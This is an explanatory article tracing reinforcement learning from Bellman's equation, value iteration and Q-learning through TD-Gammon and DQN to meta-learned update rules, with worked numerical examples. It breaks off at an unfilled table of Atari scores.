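# From hand-coded reinforcement learning to learned learning algorithms

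## What a reinforcement learning algorithm is made of, and which parts can be learned

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. The agent tries actions and receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well things went. It has to work out from these numbers what to do next time, whereas in supervised learning it would be given the right answer for every example. The procedure that uses this experience to change the agent is its update rule.

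For decades people wrote update rules by hand, as equations. Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, treats the rule as something to learn. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as learning part or all of an RL algorithm, which can mean anything from tuning a single number to replacing the whole procedure. Much of the literature dates from after 2016, though the idea goes back to the 1980s.

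### The problem the agent faces

In a simple reinforcement learning task, a robot starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 5. The robot is the agent, and the corridor and dock are its environment. At each step the agent observes a state, here the number of its cell, and takes an action, left or right. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. It then receives a reward, which is always a single number, here 1 for entering the dock and 0 for any other move. Reaching the dock ends the episode, which is one run of the task.

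Together these make up a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the corridor had a slippery floor, $P$ would include the probability of slipping, and the process would still be Markov.

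The discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that walks straight to the dock collects rewards of 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.9. A robot that first visits the left end needs six moves and gets a return of $0.9^5$, about 0.59.

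A policy $\pi(a|s)$ maps what the agent observes to probabilities over actions. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. Cell 3 has a value of 0.9 under the policy "always go right", and about 0.47 under a policy where the agent moves left or right with equal probability. Value functions can also take an action as input. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Going left once from cell 3 and then always right gives 0.729, so right is the better first move. Solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest possible expected return.

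### The parts of an RL system

Suppose the robot does not know the corridor and keeps a running estimate of $Q$. In cell 3 its estimate for "right" is 0.5. It moves right, receives a reward of 0 and arrives in cell 4, where its best estimate is 0.8. A common hand-coded rule adds the reward to the discounted next estimate to get a target of $0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The old estimate was 0.22 below this target. With a step size of 0.1, the rule closes a tenth of that gap, and the estimate becomes 0.522. Moving one prediction towards a target that contains other predictions is called bootstrapping. This one step involves most of the choices a designer has to make.

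The representation is the form in which the agent stores its estimates. For the corridor, a table with one entry per cell and action is enough. No table could hold an entry for every possible camera image, so people wrote code to compute useful features of the state, and later used deep networks that learn features from data. People usually still choose the network's architecture, though search can automate that too, as Kirsch notes in *Automating AI Research* (2025), a doctoral thesis on learned learning algorithms.

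A person chose the prediction target in the example, reward plus discounted next estimate, but an outer process can learn it instead. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), from 2020, is an update rule that is a neural network. The agent outputs a list of $n$ probabilities for each state, and the rule bootstraps from that list where a hand-coded method would use a value estimate. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule's other inputs: the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount factor, and the probability that the policy assigned to the action it took. Training determines how the rule uses the list, whose length the designers fix.

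A loss combines the agent's errors into one number that training tries to reduce. For value estimates, this is usually the squared error. Losses for policies are more complicated. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used hand-coded algorithm, includes a penalty for changing the policy too far in one update. Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) replaces only that penalty with a small neural network. Under the theory behind LPO, the penalty must never be negative, must equal zero when the policy has not changed, and must have zero slope at that point. The network's hand-designed structure guarantees these conditions, so training can produce only penalties that meet them.

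The optimiser uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss, to change the weights. Adam is the standard hand-coded example. OPEN, a learned optimiser that Goldie and colleagues also study, is a network that computes the change for each weight separately. Its inputs are the weight, its gradient, six running averages of past gradients, the stage of training, the depth of the layer and a measure of whether the downstream neuron has stopped responding. Kirsch points out that all such optimisers are given the gradient, so they cannot discover the main learning signal.

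The algorithm also has settings, or hyperparameters, such as the step size of 0.1 above. People choose them before training, or an outer process adjusts them while the rest of the rule stays as written. Starting weights can also be learned. Most systems draw them at random, but model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) learns starting weights from which a hand-coded rule adapts quickly.

Exploration matters because a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never find the dock. The simplest hand-coded remedy is to make a random move occasionally. Exploration can also be learned in at least two ways. A policy can learn to search by training on many tasks, or a learned "intrinsic" reward can encourage useful behaviour without changing the update rule.

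The last part is the set of training tasks. In ordinary RL the task is the problem to solve, but in meta-RL the choice of tasks is also part of the design because it shapes the resulting algorithm. People write most training environments by hand, but an automatic curriculum can select among them. Goldie and colleagues cite work from 2023 that did this to help LPG generalise.

### Inner loop and outer loop

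Beck and colleagues define an RL algorithm as a function $f$ that maps the data $\mathcal{D}$ (the states, actions and rewards gathered so far) to the parameters $\phi$ of a policy. $f$ also determines how to gather the data. In hand-coded RL, people write $f$, whereas in meta-RL, $f$ has its own parameters $\theta$, so that $\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$. Another procedure trains $\theta$.

Running $f_\theta$ on one task is the inner loop. Changing $\theta$ so that the inner loop learns better is the outer loop. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the split to papers from the early 1990s and describes it as fast learning on one side and slower learning about learning on the other. The outer loop repeats the following steps:

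1. Draw a task from the task distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$, the collection of training tasks with their probabilities.
2. Run the inner loop on it for a trial, a series of episodes on the same task with memory kept between them.
3. Measure the returns, and adjust $\theta$ to raise them.

After this meta-training, $\theta$ stays frozen, and only the inner loop runs on new tasks.

The corridor becomes a meta-RL problem if the dock is in cell 1 in half of the tasks and in cell 5 in the other half, and the robot isn't told which. Suppose each trial has two episodes. In the first, the robot can only pick an end and try it, which takes two moves if it guesses right and six if it guesses wrong. In the second, a good learner goes straight to the dock. The cell number alone no longer determines the best action, which now also depends on which task the robot is in. Beck and colleagues treat the task's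 identity as a hidden part of the state, so the best policy has to depend on the trial's history or some summary of it.

The outer loop maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{h=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_h)\right]\right]$$

where $H$ is the number of episodes in a trial, $G(\tau_h)$ is the return of episode $h$, counting from 0, and $K$ is the first episode whose return counts. With $K=0$ the robot pays for its wrong guesses. With $K=1$ the first episode is free, and a free period favours riskier exploration than an agent would otherwise learn.

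Designers have some freedom over what each loop learns. In hierarchical RL, a high-level policy chooses among lower-level skills. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes two arrangements. In one, the inner loop trains the skills and the high-level policy, while the outer loop learns the skills' subgoals and stopping conditions. In the other, the outer loop learns the skills, and the inner loop adapts only the high-level policy to the current task.

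Human designers are still needed, but according to Beck and colleagues, their effort moves from writing the algorithm to building the training environments and choosing what form the learned part may take. Someone also has to design the outer loop, and Kirsch asks whether anything has then been gained. He answers that the outer loop can be simple and use data inefficiently, provided that the algorithm it finds works well on tasks far from those it trained on. Meta-training needs much more data than ordinary training, and Kirsch's condition is hard to meet because meta-training fits the learned algorithm to its training tasks, which may leave it less general than the hand-coded rule it was meant to replace.

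### Three things called a learned learning algorithm

The phrase "learned learning algorithm" has at least three meanings in this literature, and claims about one often fail for another.

In one sense, the learning happens in a network's activations while its weights stay fixed. A recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each step to the next, receives the last action and reward along with the current state. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how this works. An ordinary RL algorithm trains the weights in the outer loop, and the trained weights then implement a different learning algorithm, which runs in the activations and keeps learning after the weights are frozen. In the corridor, the hidden state after the first episode would depend on where the dock was, and the robot would use it to choose its next move. RL², a method from 2016, works this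 way, as does in-context RL with transformers, where the history is in the network's input. Clearing the hidden state or the input erases everything the agent had learned about the task.

A neural update rule is a separate network whose output changes the agent's weights. Some of these rules produce the new weights directly. Others, such as LPG, supply the targets or the loss, and ordinary gradient descent then updates the weights. In both cases, the robot stores what it learns about the dock in its own weights, so the learning outlasts the episode. More importantly, a researcher can reuse the rule on a new agent, without the agents that helped to train it. The update rules discovered in the DiscoRL project are of this type.

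The search can also produce program code, such as an equation for a loss or a whole training procedure. Code is discrete, so gradients cannot guide the search directly. Evolutionary methods mutate programs and keep those that score well, and more recent systems use a language model to propose the next candidate. The resulting program updates an agent's weights as a hand-written rule would, and people can read it, at least in principle.

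The boundary between activations and weights is less firm than these descriptions suggest. Kirsch observes that activations can be regarded as weights that encode a program, and that certain transformers are mathematically equivalent to networks that rewrite weights. Still, the practical difference is large. In RL², the learning algorithm and the policy are one network, so there is no separate rule to apply to another agent. The time scales also differ. Beck and colleagues class RL² as a few-shot method, meant to adapt within a handful of episodes to tasks like those in training, and LPG as a many-shot method, whose inner loop may run for thousands of episodes.

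The form an algorithm takes is separate from how researchers found it. Goldie and colleagues distinguish the meta-learned algorithm from the meta-learning algorithm that produces it. For example, the penalty in LPO could come from an evolved network, a formula fitted to that network, or a language model writing code.

### Where the main methods fall

The table compares four methods by what people fix and what is learned. DQN, the deep Q-network, is a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games from screen images. The entries for discovered update rules describe LPG.

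| Method | What people fix | What an outer loop learns beforehand | What changes on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | The update equation and a complete model of the task | Nothing | A table of values, computed from the model |
| DQN | Target, loss, optimiser, exploration and architecture | Nothing | The network's weights, and with them its representation of states |
| RL² | Architecture, outer-loop RL algorithm and task distribution | The weights of a recurrent network | The hidden state only |
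| Discovered update rules | The rule's inputs and architecture, the outer loop and the training tasks | The parameters of the rule | The weights of a fresh agent |

Value iteration is a planning method, whereas the others learn from experience. It calculates the values from known transition probabilities and rewards. Given a full description of the corridor, it would find the best route before the robot moved.

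## 1957 to the 1990s: value iteration, Q-learning and linear approximation

### Bellman's equation

Value iteration belongs to dynamic programming, a family of methods that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described the problems he had in mind. A system has a state, which a set of numbers describes, and at certain times someone has to make a decision about it. Three years later Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian decision process*, studied an equation that had come up in work on when to replace industrial equipment. In the notation of Markov decision processes, the equation that now carries his name is

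$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the optimal value of state $s$, the highest expected return any policy can get from there. The bracket adds the reward for an action to the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states the action might lead to. $V^*(s)$ equals the bracket's value for the best action.

Each state has one such equation, and the unknown values appear on both sides. With finitely many states and a discount factor below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies all the equations. An agent that has these values and a model of the task needs to look only one step ahead, because the value of the next state already accounts for later rewards.

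### Value iteration

Value iteration turns the equation into an update rule. It starts from any guess $V_0$ and computes new values from the old ones:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_k(s') \right]$$

A sweep is one pass over all the states. Take a task with two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. In A the agent can "stay", which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in A, or "go", which gives a reward of 0 and takes it to B. In B it stays for ever and receives a reward of 2 at every step. The optimal value of B is therefore $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. Going to B from A is worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ and staying in A for ever is worth 10, so the optimal value of A is 18.

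Starting from zero, value iteration gives the following numbers. The last column is the larger of the two states' errors.

| Sweep | "Stay" in A | "Go" in A | Value of A | Value of B | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |

The best action in A changes to "go" at the third sweep. If all values start at zero, each value after $k$ sweeps is the best return the agent could collect in $k$ steps. Moving to B doesn't increase that return over one or two steps, but it does over three.

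The largest error shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each sweep, and the reason is general. Let $e_k$ be the largest error after sweep $k$. For any one action, compare the bracket computed from $V_k$ with the bracket computed from $V^*$. The rewards cancel. What remains is $\gamma$ times an average of the errors at the next states, and an average of errors cannot exceed the largest of them, so the two brackets differ by at most $\gamma e_k$. This holds for every action. If two lists of numbers differ by at most $\gamma e_k$ in every position, their maxima differ by at most $\gamma e_k$ too. Therefore

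$$e_{k+1} \le \gamma e_k \quad\text{and}\quad e_k \le \gamma^k e_0$$

In the example, the error falls below 0.1 after 51 sweeps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same task would need 757 sweeps, partly because the values are ten times larger.

Computing the error requires $V^*$, which is unknown in practice, so the usual approach is to stop when a sweep changes the values only slightly. If the largest change in a sweep is $\delta$, the error before that sweep was at most $\delta + e_{k+1}$, and combining this with the inequality above gives $e_{k+1} \le \gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The largest change in the third sweep was 1.62, which gives a bound of 14.58, exactly the error in the table. The policy was already optimal by then, although the values were still far off.

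Policy iteration takes advantage of this. Howard (2002) recalls suspecting that he could find the best policy directly, without value iteration, and working on the idea for about six months. The problem behind it came from the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company and was proprietary, so he published the method in 1960 with artificial examples. Policy iteration computes the full value of one policy, switches to the actions that look best under those values, and repeats. In the two-state task, the policy "stay" gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 20. In A, "go" is then worth 18 and "stay" is worth 10, so the policy changes to "go" there. Under the new policy, staying in A for one more step would be worth $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$, which is less than 18, so the method stops.

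Dynamic programming is more efficient than trying out every policy. A task with 20 states and two actions has over a million deterministic policies, while the work for dynamic programming grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. Sutton and Barto write in *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, that it can handle millions of states. However, the number of states often grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, which Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, so a single sweep at a million states per second would take about three million years (Sutton and Barto say only that it would take more than a thousand).

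### Learning without a model

Both methods also need the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. An agent that lacks them can only act and observe what happens. The most direct way for it to estimate a state's value is the Monte Carlo method, in which the agent waits until the end of an episode and then moves its estimate towards the return that followed that state.

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed an alternative that learns from the difference between successive predictions. Its simplest version, TD(0), makes this update after each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$:

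$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Where Bellman's equation sums over all possible next states, TD(0) uses only the one the agent reached. A small step size averages out the randomness in those next states over many visits. TD(0) also omits the maximum in Bellman's equation, because it estimates the value of whatever policy the agent is following.

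Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a drive home from work. A driver leaving the highway predicts that he will be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a truck and predicts 10 more. He gets home 23 minutes after leaving the highway. The Monte Carlo target for his first prediction is 23 minutes, which he learns only when he gets home. The TD target is $10 + 10 = 20$ minutes, which he can compute as soon as he makes the second prediction. With a step size of one half, Monte Carlo raises the first prediction from 15 to 19 minutes and TD raises it to 17.5.

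So TD learns earlier, but from a target that may be wrong. Another of their examples shows why it can still be the better method. Suppose an agent has seen eight episodes. One started in state X, moved to Y with no reward, and ended with no reward. The other seven started in Y, and six of them ended with a reward of 1. The natural estimate for the value of Y is 3/4, because six of the eight visits to Y ended with a reward of 1. If both methods train repeatedly on these episodes until their estimates stop changing, Monte Carlo gives X a value of 0, because the only return that followed X was 0. TD gives X a value of 3/4, because X led to Y and Y is worth 3/4. The Monte Carlo value for X matches the observed return exactly, but if the process is Markov, the TD value should predict new episodes better. In effect, TD computes the values that would be correct if the frequencies in the data were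 the true probabilities.

When Sutton and Barto wrote, nobody had proved that TD learns faster in general. In their experiments on a five-state random walk, TD consistently had the lower error, averaged over 100 runs.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used a form of temporal-difference learning in 1959, and a TD(0) rule appeared in work by Ian Witten in the 1970s. In his 1988 paper, Sutton observed that such methods had remained poorly understood. He proved that they converge in special cases and argued that for most real prediction problems they need less memory and less peak computation than conventional methods.

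The paper also introduced TD($\lambda$), a family of methods that ranges from TD(0) to Monte Carlo depending on $\lambda$, which a person chooses. After each step, TD($\lambda$) applies the TD error to the latest state and to earlier ones, with a weight that is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ for each step back. With $\lambda = 0$ only the latest state changes, while with $\lambda = 1$ the updates over an episode add up to roughly the Monte Carlo update.

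### Q-learning

TD(0) predicts how well a given policy will do, but doesn't say which action to take. State values alone aren't enough to choose one either, because the agent would need a model to know where each action leads. In his doctoral thesis of 1989, Chris Watkins solved both problems by learning values for actions. Q-learning makes the same update as the robot in the corridor did:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

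Suppose an agent in the two-state task starts with the estimates value iteration produced after two sweeps: 1.9 for "stay" in A, 1.8 for "go" in A, and 3.8 for the only action in B. The agent doesn't know the rewards or where "go" leads. It tries "go", receives 0 and arrives in B. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times 3.8 = 3.42$, so the error is $3.42 - 1.8 = 1.62$. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for "go" rises to 1.962. This is higher than the estimate for "stay", so this one experience has changed the agent's preferred action in A.

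Value iteration would have set the entry to 3.42 at once, which is safe in this task because nothing is random. When outcomes vary, a single transition may be unrepresentative, so the step size limits how much it changes the estimate. On average, though, the Q-learning target equals the value that a value iteration update would compute for that state and action. Watkins and Dayan (1992) accordingly described the method in *Q-Learning* as incremental dynamic programming with limited computational demands.

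They also gave a detailed proof that the estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1. The proof assumes a finite MDP with bounded rewards and a table with a separate entry for each state and action. In addition, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ used for each entry must satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

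The first condition ensures that the steps are large enough in total to correct any initial error, and the second makes them shrink fast enough for the noise to die out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, so the estimates would keep fluctuating in a random environment.

The two-state task shows why the agent has to keep trying every action. With the earlier estimates of 1.9 for "stay" and 1.8 for "go", an agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate will stay. The estimate for "stay" then climbs towards 10, the true value of staying for ever, while the estimate for "go" remains at 1.8. The agent never leaves A, and gets a return of 10 when it could have got 18. An $\varepsilon$-greedy policy prevents this by choosing a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$.

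Q-learning can learn the optimal values even while the agent acts partly at random, because its target uses the maximum value over the possible next actions, regardless of which one the agent takes. Singh and colleagues define an off-policy algorithm as one that may update its estimates using hypothetical actions. An on-policy algorithm uses only the actions the agent actually takes. Sarsa is on-policy, and its update is the same as Q-learning's except that the value of the actual next action replaces the maximum.

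Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and Sarsa on a grid where the shortest path to the goal runs along a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Q-learning learns the values of the path along the edge, which is optimal for an agent that makes no random moves, but this agent does make them and sometimes falls. Sarsa takes the random moves into account, so it learns a longer, safer path and collects more reward during training. If $\varepsilon$ gradually went to zero, both would end up on the optimal path.

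Taking the maximum also tends to make the target too high. If several actions are all worth exactly 0 but the agent's estimates are noisy, some estimates will be above zero and some below, and the largest will usually be positive. In one of Sutton and Barto's tests, the agent could end the episode at once for a reward of 0, or move to a state with many actions whose rewards averaged $-0.1$ but varied widely. Q-learning strongly preferred the second option at first. Double Q-learning almost removes the problem by keeping two independent tables, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value.

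### Features in place of tables

Besides their size, another problem with tables is that each entry is learned separately. If a backgammon program learns that a position is bad, its estimate for a position that differs by one irrelevant checker doesn't change, and the program will almost never see the same position twice. A method for large tasks has to generalise from states it has visited to similar ones.

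The simplest way is linear approximation, which estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of hand-coded numerical features $x_1(s), \dots, x_d(s)$:

$$\hat V(s) = w_1 x_1(s) + w_2 x_2(s) + \dots + w_d x_d(s)$$

The agent learns the $d$ weights. The TD(0) update changes each weight in proportion to its feature:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\right] x_i(s)$$

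A table is the special case of linear approximation with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others. With fewer features than states, every update also changes the estimates for other states that share those features. This lets the agent generalise, and the choice of features determines which states it treats as similar. For a mobile robot, Sutton and Barto suggest features for location, remaining battery power and recent sonar readings.

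Choosing features takes some knowledge of the task. When a cart has to keep a pole balanced upright, for example, a high angular velocity means that the pole is about to fall if it is already leaning far over, but can mean that it is righting itself if it is near upright. A weighted sum with one feature for the angle and one for the velocity cannot represent this, because the velocity would have to count as bad in one case and good in the other. The designer has to notice the problem and add a feature that combines angle and velocity.

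Adding every possible combination isn't practical. If $k$ numbers describe the state and the designer allows powers of each up to $n$, there are $(n+1)^k$ polynomial features. With eight numbers and powers up to 5, that is about 1.7 million.

Tile coding is a more efficient scheme. The designer lays several grids over the state space, slightly offset from one another, and makes one feature for every cell of every grid. A feature is 1 if the state falls in its cell and 0 otherwise. Four grids of 16 cells give 64 features, and exactly four of them are 1 for any state. Two nearby states share most of their cells, so what the agent learns about one largely carries over to the other. Large cells let the agent generalize across more states early in training, while the final precision depends more on the total number of features. The designer still picks the size, shape and number of the grids.

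Even with sensible features, bootstrapping can harm the result. In *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*, Bertsekas (1995) gave a simple example in which TD($\lambda$) finds the best least-squares fit at $\lambda = 1$, but its estimates get worse as $\lambda$ falls towards 0. In some cases they become very poor. With a table, every value of $\lambda$ leads to the same correct answer.

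### How the estimates can diverge

When an agent combines approximation with bootstrapping and off-policy data, its estimates can grow without limit, which is a more serious problem than a poor but stable fit. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad.

A small example shows how. Two states share a single weight $w$. The feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so their estimated values are $w$ and $2w$. The first state leads to the second, and the second ends the episode. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. Suppose $w$ starts at 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1.

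An update in the first state has the target $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. The estimate is 10, and the update raises the weight by a tenth of the gap, to 10.8. This also raises the estimate for the second state from 20 to 21.6, so the next target is 19.44. The target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. Every such update multiplies $w$ by 1.08, and after a hundred updates $w$ is about 22,000.

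Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents this:

- With on-policy data, the agent also updates the second state each time it passes through. The target there is 0, and the update multiplies $w$ by 0.6. A whole episode multiplies it by $1.08 \times 0.6$, or about 0.65, and $w$ goes to zero. Off-policy data can lack this correction. If the agent always leaves the second state by an action that the policy under evaluation would never take, those steps carry no information about that policy, and the learner has to skip them.
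- Without bootstrapping, the target in the first state is the actual return, which is 0. Each update multiplies $w$ by 0.9.
- With a table, the two states have separate entries, so raising one leaves the other where it was.

Leemon Baird published the best-known example in 1995. In its usual form it has seven states and eight weights, and all rewards are again zero. The value of each of the first six states is twice its own weight plus a weight shared by all seven states. The seventh state's value is its own weight plus twice the shared weight. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state, but the data come from a different policy that visits all seven equally often. Most updates therefore move the value of one of the first six states towards that of the seventh, and the shared weight drives the seventh's value up, as in the small example. This happens even though the features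 can represent the true values exactly, with every weight set to zero. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, notes that Baird first used the example to show that TD(0) diverges, and that researchers have tested off-policy algorithms on it ever since.

Choosing actions adds difficulties. Baird and Moore, in *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning*, tabulated which value-based methods had convergence guarantees. For several combinations of task and training data, known counterexamples showed that the method could diverge or oscillate between the best and worst possible policies, even with unlimited training and slowly decreasing step sizes.

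The trouble arises because the TD update isn't a true gradient. It treats the target as fixed, although the target depends on the same weights. Baird's remedy, the residual-gradient algorithm, takes the full gradient of the squared error in Bellman's equation and converges. Sutton and Barto give several reasons it hasn't replaced TD. It learns much more slowly. In a random environment it needs two independent samples of the next state, and outside a simulator the agent gets only one. It can also converge to the wrong values. In one of their examples, two starting states look identical to the agent, but one leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The later states have separate weights, so the agent can represent both values exactly. TD learns them, but the residual-gradient algorithm converges to 3/4 and 1/4.

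Gradient-TD algorithms, which minimise a different error, later removed the divergence on Baird's example, as Yao points out. But they came long after the 1990s, when designers had no general guarantee that Q-learning would work with approximation.

### TD-Gammon

Neural networks, which learn their own features, had even weaker guarantees. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Gerald Tesauro of IBM asked whether TD($\lambda$) could nevertheless train a network on a complex real-world problem, and he used backgammon as his test case. The resulting program, TD-Gammon, was the most impressive success of reinforcement learning in the 1990s.

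The network takes a board position as input and estimates the probabilities of the possible results. To choose a move, the program evaluates the position that each legal move for the current dice roll would lead to and picks the move with the best one. It doesn't need to learn action values because the rules determine the position after a move. During training, the program plays both sides. After each move, TD($\lambda$) adjusts the network's weights to bring the previous predictions closer to the new one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the new prediction as the target.

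The network starts with random weights and so plays at random. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that the first games could last for hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. A version that received only the raw board position still reached about the level of Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from moves chosen by human experts. He then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, and tested the improved versions against some of the world's best players:

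| Version | Training games | Result against human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |

The improvement came from looking further ahead as well as from training. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 considered the opponent's possible replies, whereas version 1.0 considered only its own move. Forty games is a small sample for a game with dice, but a longer match in 1998 had a similar result. According to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, the program lost to the world champion by 8 points over 100 games. The article also says that expert players adopted some of the program's unconventional opening moves.

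TD-Gammon used bootstrapping and approximation, but it avoided the third part of the triad by learning on-policy, from the games it was playing. On-policy learning doesn't guarantee that a neural network will converge, but it may have helped. Backgammon also suited the method because the dice push the game into new positions even when the program always plays the move it rates highest, so Tesauro needed no separate exploration rule. Training through play also concentrates learning on positions that occur in games. Sutton and Barto remark that TD-Gammon might play badly in a large fraction of all possible positions and still play well against experts.

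TD-Gammon learned only the weights of its network. Tesauro chose how to encode the board, which expert features to add, how many hidden units the network had, and how far ahead the program searched. He also set the step size and $\lambda$, and decided that the program should learn by playing itself. The program used Sutton's rule to turn each game into weight changes, and that rule was written by hand and stayed fixed throughout. For other tasks of the period, designers also had to supply an exploration rule and usually all of the features. DQN later learned its features from screen images, but it still used the target Watkins wrote down in 1989.

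## 2013 to 2017: deep Q-networks and deep policy gradients

Researchers who tried TD-Gammon's method on chess, Go and checkers had less success, and many came to believe that it worked only for backgammon. Neural networks could also make Q-learning diverge, so most of the field kept to linear approximation. Two decades after TD-Gammon, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tried again with a much larger network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play seven Atari 2600 games from the screen images and the score.

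### How DQN learns

DQN estimates action values with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Its input is the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Preprocessing shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so the four frames in a state contain 28,224 numbers. The network has one output for each joystick action, so a single pass gives the values of all the actions. Training shapes the filters to detect useful features, so programmers don't have to specify what a ball or an enemy looks like.

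For one transition from $s$ to $s'$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\bar\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\bar\theta$ for an older copy of them. The expression in brackets is the error that Watkins's Q-learning rule corrects. Gradient descent treats the target as fixed, which gives the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\bar\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right]\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

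With a linear approximation, the gradient at the end of the update rule is the list of features. DQN instead uses features learned by a neural network. It also combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which together are known as the deadly triad. Three additions helped keep training stable.

With **experience replay**, the agent stores up to a million recent transitions and trains on random batches of 32. Without it, the agent would train on consecutive frames, which are nearly identical. Thirty-two decisions in a row cover about two seconds of play, and the network would fit those two seconds at the expense of everything else. Training on consecutive frames also risks a feedback loop. If "left" looks best, the agent gathers data mostly from the left of the screen, and when its preference switches to "right", the data switch too. A large memory dampens these swings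 by averaging over many past policies. Replay also lets the agent learn from each transition more than once. The later version of DQN draws 32 transitions for every four decisions, so it uses each one about eight times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

**The target network.** In the two-state example of divergence, the states had values $w$ and $2w$, and every update in the first state raised the target along with the estimate. Computing the target from a separate copy of the weights, $\bar w$, keeps it fixed until the weights are copied again. If $\bar w = 10$, the target is 18. If the agent trains only on the first state, the weight still grows without limit, because $w$ rises to 18 and the next target is 32.4. But if the replay memory supplies both states equally often, the agent also trains on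 the second state's target of 0. The best fit to both targets is then 0.36 times the old weight, so $w$ shrinks towards zero from one copy to the next. The 2013 algorithm computed its targets from the current weights. A larger version added the separate copy in 2015.

Some games award single points and others award hundreds, so a step size that suits one game could be far too large for another. DQN therefore clips rewards during training, treating every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1, which keeps the errors on a similar scale across games. But the agent then can't distinguish large rewards from small ones, so it learns to score often, even when fewer, larger rewards would give a higher total.

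None of this guarantees convergence. Mnih and colleagues simply observed no divergence in any of their experiments.

### Atari in 2013 and 2015

The 2013 agents trained on 10 million frames per game, about 46 hours of play at normal speed. Only one setting differed across the seven games. The agent normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders this made the blinking lasers invisible, so the designers changed it to every third.

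The table gives average scores. The Sarsa agent used linear approximation with hand-designed features. The "contingency" agent added a learned representation of the parts of the screen under the player's control. The human score is an expert's median after about two hours of playing each game.

| Game | Random | Sarsa | Contingency | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
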